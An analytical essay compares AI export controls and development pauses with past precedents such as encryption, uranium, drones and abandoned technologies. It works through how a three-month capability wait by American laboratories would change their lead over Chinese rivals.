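People who argue about restricting AI draw on different precedents. Opponents of controls cite encryption and satellites, where they think American rules mainly helped foreign competitors. Supporters cite uranium, which few countries could obtain, and others look for technologies that people chose not to build. They often disagree because they have different parts of AI in mind. Chips, for example, are far harder to copy than models or ideas.

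### Lewis and the failures of export control

James Lewis of CEPA argues that since the 1980s American officials have repeatedly underestimated other countries' ability to find substitutes. His examples are encryption, computers, communications satellites, machine tools, imaging satellites and drones. After the Soviet Union used imported machine tools to make quieter submarine propellers, the United States tightened its controls, which Lewis says drove American toolmakers out of business. Officials were so cautious about selling imaging satellites that foreign companies built their own. When Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey developed cheaper ones and became a strong competitor. Lewis expects the chip controls to leave China with stronger chip and AI industries.

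Lewis's cases show that foreign industries grew after American refusals, but not how much they would have grown anyway. The propeller machines came from Japan and Norway, so American toolmakers already had capable foreign competitors. He also says that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the encryption rules ended, yet American companies dominated most software markets throughout. Turkey's drones are a better example, because Turkey had first asked to buy the American product.

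Lewis grants that a few controls have worked, such as those on military jet-engine parts, which covered the designs and manufacturing know-how as well as the parts themselves. This exception suggests that a control can last if very few people know how to make the product.

### The case for controlling hardware

Supporters of chip controls accept much of this argument about software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and non-military data, because it thought such controls would probably fail and might harm American companies. It recommended controlling chipmaking equipment instead, because only a few companies in allied countries can build it. CSET gave this advice before the United States restricted AI chips, and warned that restricting chips before equipment would push China to build its own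 chip factories.

Washington and its allies followed the advice only partly. China never got EUV machines, but it could buy older lithography machines for years. Both parts of CSET's argument have held up so far. China has invested in replacing foreign chips, and its lack of equipment still limits how many chips it can make.

In April 2026 Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, told Congress that selling China the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the race to the moon (Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026)). His case is stronger than the comparison suggests, because the Soviet Union built excellent rockets of its own, while China still makes only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does.

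### Chips, models and ideas

The table compares four parts of AI on the features that did most to determine whether earlier controls worked.

| | Cost of copying | Suppliers | Foreign availability | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very high, since a copier needs advanced factories | A few designers, mostly using one manufacturer | Low | Moderate: large data centres are visible, but small shipments are not |
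| Closed models | Almost nothing with stolen weights, more through distillation | A few companies, mostly American | Moderate, since the best foreign models are months behind | Moderate for customers' use, low for theft |
| Open-weight models | Almost nothing | Many, with the best mostly Chinese | Complete after release | Very low |
| Research ideas | Low for a skilled team | Thousands of researchers | High after publication or rediscovery | Very low |

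Lewis's argument is strongest for open-weight models and research ideas, and his opponents' is strongest for chips. Closed models fall in between, because their developers can cut off customers but may not notice a theft. Restricting one part of AI can also shift activity to another. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the January 2025 rule's exemption for open weights gave countries with limited access a reason to back open-source AI.

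Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four earlier technologies. Nuclear weapons were dangerous and expensive, and required materials that governments could track. Encryption also raised security concerns, but it was cheap to develop and it spread as software. The early internet seemed to pose little danger, so the American government paid for much of the research and let engineers set the standards. In genetic engineering, a fairly small group of scientists agreed on the risks and worked with physical materials that laboratories could contain.

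Vermeer thinks the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI remains expensive and needs hardware that governments can monitor, an international agency like the one for atomic energy might work. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to industry, as they did with the internet. If AI becomes both dangerous and cheap, he prefers the norms and partnerships used for genetic engineering to the export limits placed on encryption. He warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights.

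An AI ability can move from one of these categories to another. An ability that takes a huge data centre to develop today may need much less computing power once methods improve, and someone may publish the weights. Controls modelled on those for uranium may therefore work for a few years and then fail, even if officials enforce them perfectly.

Hatz reviews works on the nuclear analogy by Sastry and colleagues and by Baker, among others. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear parallel. Baker argues that inspectors could still verify an AI agreement about as well as they verified nuclear ones if they focused on hardware.

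Hatz answers critics of the analogy by arguing that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can show which policies to avoid. Her examples include the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because by then each was vulnerable to the other. These are useful warnings, but they come from one technology and one rivalry, so they can't show how likely an AI agreement is.

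### Denial abroad and regulation at home

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't stop AI from spreading by denying it to foreigners, but could regulate it at home without losing its lead. They published the essay on 1 July, the day Anthropic's Fable model returned.

To support the first claim, they point out that Chinese models drew closer to American ones during three years of chip controls. But the gap might have closed faster without the controls, so this does not show that they failed. They also note that Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the June order and promoted it as available across borders. Training a model takes longer than a day, so the order could have affected only the timing of the release and how Zhipu advertised it.

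Their point about staff is stronger. They report that up to 70 per cent of technical employees at leading American laboratories were born abroad, so a ban on foreign users can shut out people who build the models. The figure overstates the problem somewhat because some of these employees must have become American citizens, but excluding even a much smaller share would disrupt research.

For the second claim, Graylin and Rosenwasser cite China's own rules. A company there must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025. This is good evidence against the idea that China leaves its AI companies alone. But it does not show whether the rules held back innovation, because nobody knows how many models companies would have launched without them, or how much sooner.

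Drug regulation offers better evidence on cost, since the 1962 efficacy rule seems to have roughly doubled the research cost of each new American drug. Like that rule, an approval rule for AI would bind foreign companies selling in the United States, but a Chinese developer could still release a model abroad while its American competitor waited for permission.

### Technologies that people left alone

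Some writers think the usual precedents are misleading because they all involve technologies that somebody eventually built. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who fear AI should at least consider not building it. She thinks slowing a technology is more ordinary than AI researchers assume. Her organisation, AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others.

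AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The incentive to pursue it is probably weaker than that figure suggests, because the benefits of a cooler climate would be spread across many countries, while an AI company can charge its customers directly.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 possible cases of technologies being delayed or abandoned, many of which still need investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. For centuries English investors neglected mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but the United States never built it. Governments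 also gave up nuclear-powered aircraft because of the danger and the cost.

Maas thinks historians underestimate restraint because abandoned technologies leave few records. Suppose governments and companies seriously considered 100 technologies, built 70 and abandoned 30. If all 70 left good records but only ten of the abandoned ones did, a historian would find ten abandonments among 80 technologies, a rate of 12.5 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent.

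A second problem can bias the estimate the other way, because many technologies were abandoned as unworkable or too expensive. If people gave up only ten of the 30 out of concern about harm, the true rate of restraint was 10 per cent, and a historian who counted every recorded abandonment would overestimate it. Maas acknowledges that motives are often hard to establish, and his example of early electric cars shows this. He attributes their decline partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries may explain it better.

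A list of 160 cases of restraint can't show how often restraint happens without a matching list of technologies that people pursued. Nuclear weapons come closest to providing one. Countries considered or began between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This is the best evidence in the collection that governments can give up something powerful. But many of those countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and none was giving up a product it could sell to millions of people.

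Maas thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned projects needed many years of work before they could earn anything, and a single institution controlled each one. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model, and several of them compete.

Scientists' efforts to restrain their own work have a mixed record too. Vermeer attributes the success of the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research to a small community that agreed on a narrow set of technical risks. Researchers were less successful at stopping the editing of human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, despite his country's rules and earlier calls for a moratorium. In 2023 an open letter proposed a pause in AI development, but even many of its signatories ignored it.

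### Amodei's speed limit

Agreement within the industry had grown by 2026. In September, Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support.

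In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. The law would also impose a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve later ones. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

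The waiting period would slow research but not stop it, because staff could keep working with older models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60–90 day rule starting in January 2027 would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median results from a highly uncertain model, which assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay sets back dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

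### A three-month wait, worked through

In a simpler and harsher case, a wait could erase a lead. Suppose that American laboratories are three months ahead of a foreign rival and stop for three months all work on making their models more capable, while the rival keeps working. Both sides normally advance at the same speed, and the Americans resume at their old speed without gaining anything from ideas they had while waiting.

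| Case | American progress during the wait | Rival's progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is unaffected | 0 months | 3 months | 0 months |
| Half the rival's progress depends on new American models | 0 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Both sides wait | 0 months | 0 months | 3 months |

If the wait doesn't affect the rival, the rival catches up, and a second wait would put it three months ahead. The result depends heavily on the starting gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. If the gap is seven months, the Americans would still lead by four months after one wait.

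China would probably be affected, because its laboratories learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not do so. That suggests heavy dependence, but it measures the size of the gap, not the speed of Chinese progress, so the one-half in the table is only an illustration.

It may also be too favourable to the Americans. A rival three months behind can keep learning from models that are already public, though it has less left to copy as it catches up. Suppose it makes half a month of progress on its own each month, plus one-sixth of the gap at the start of that month. With a three-month gap, that adds up to a full month of progress, which matches the Americans' normal pace and keeps the gap stable. Over a three-month wait, the American lead would shrink from 3 months to 2, then 1.2, then 0.5. Once the Americans resumed, the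 rival would have too little left to copy to match their pace, and after six months the lead would be back to just over two months. A rival that made a full month of progress each month without copying would draw level during the wait and still be level six months later.

If a developer sells a new model to the public during the wait, a Chinese laboratory can use it for research before the developer is allowed to. Chinese laboratories can't learn from a model that the developer holds back, so ChinaTalk thinks longer delays before release might preserve the true American lead.

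Limiting computing power, which Lifland prefers to Amodei's capability thresholds, would have a different drawback. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which gives them a 13-month lead before accounting for distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, giving up half their computing power would shorten the Americans' lead by about three months.

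When both sides wait, the leader stays ahead and everything arrives three months later. But if the rival secretly keeps working at half speed, the result is the same as in the second case. Inspectors might notice a large training run because it needs so many chips, but they would struggle to detect small experiments or new ideas.

Getting China to agree would be even harder. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The Soviet Union seems to have objected to the Baruch Plan for the same reason. If both countries waited equally long, the United States would keep its lead, which makes the idea attractive to the American government but gives China a reason to refuse.

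Lifland wants the United States to pause first to show it is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly if China insists on racing. In the example, the negotiators would have three months before a rival unaffected by the pause caught up.
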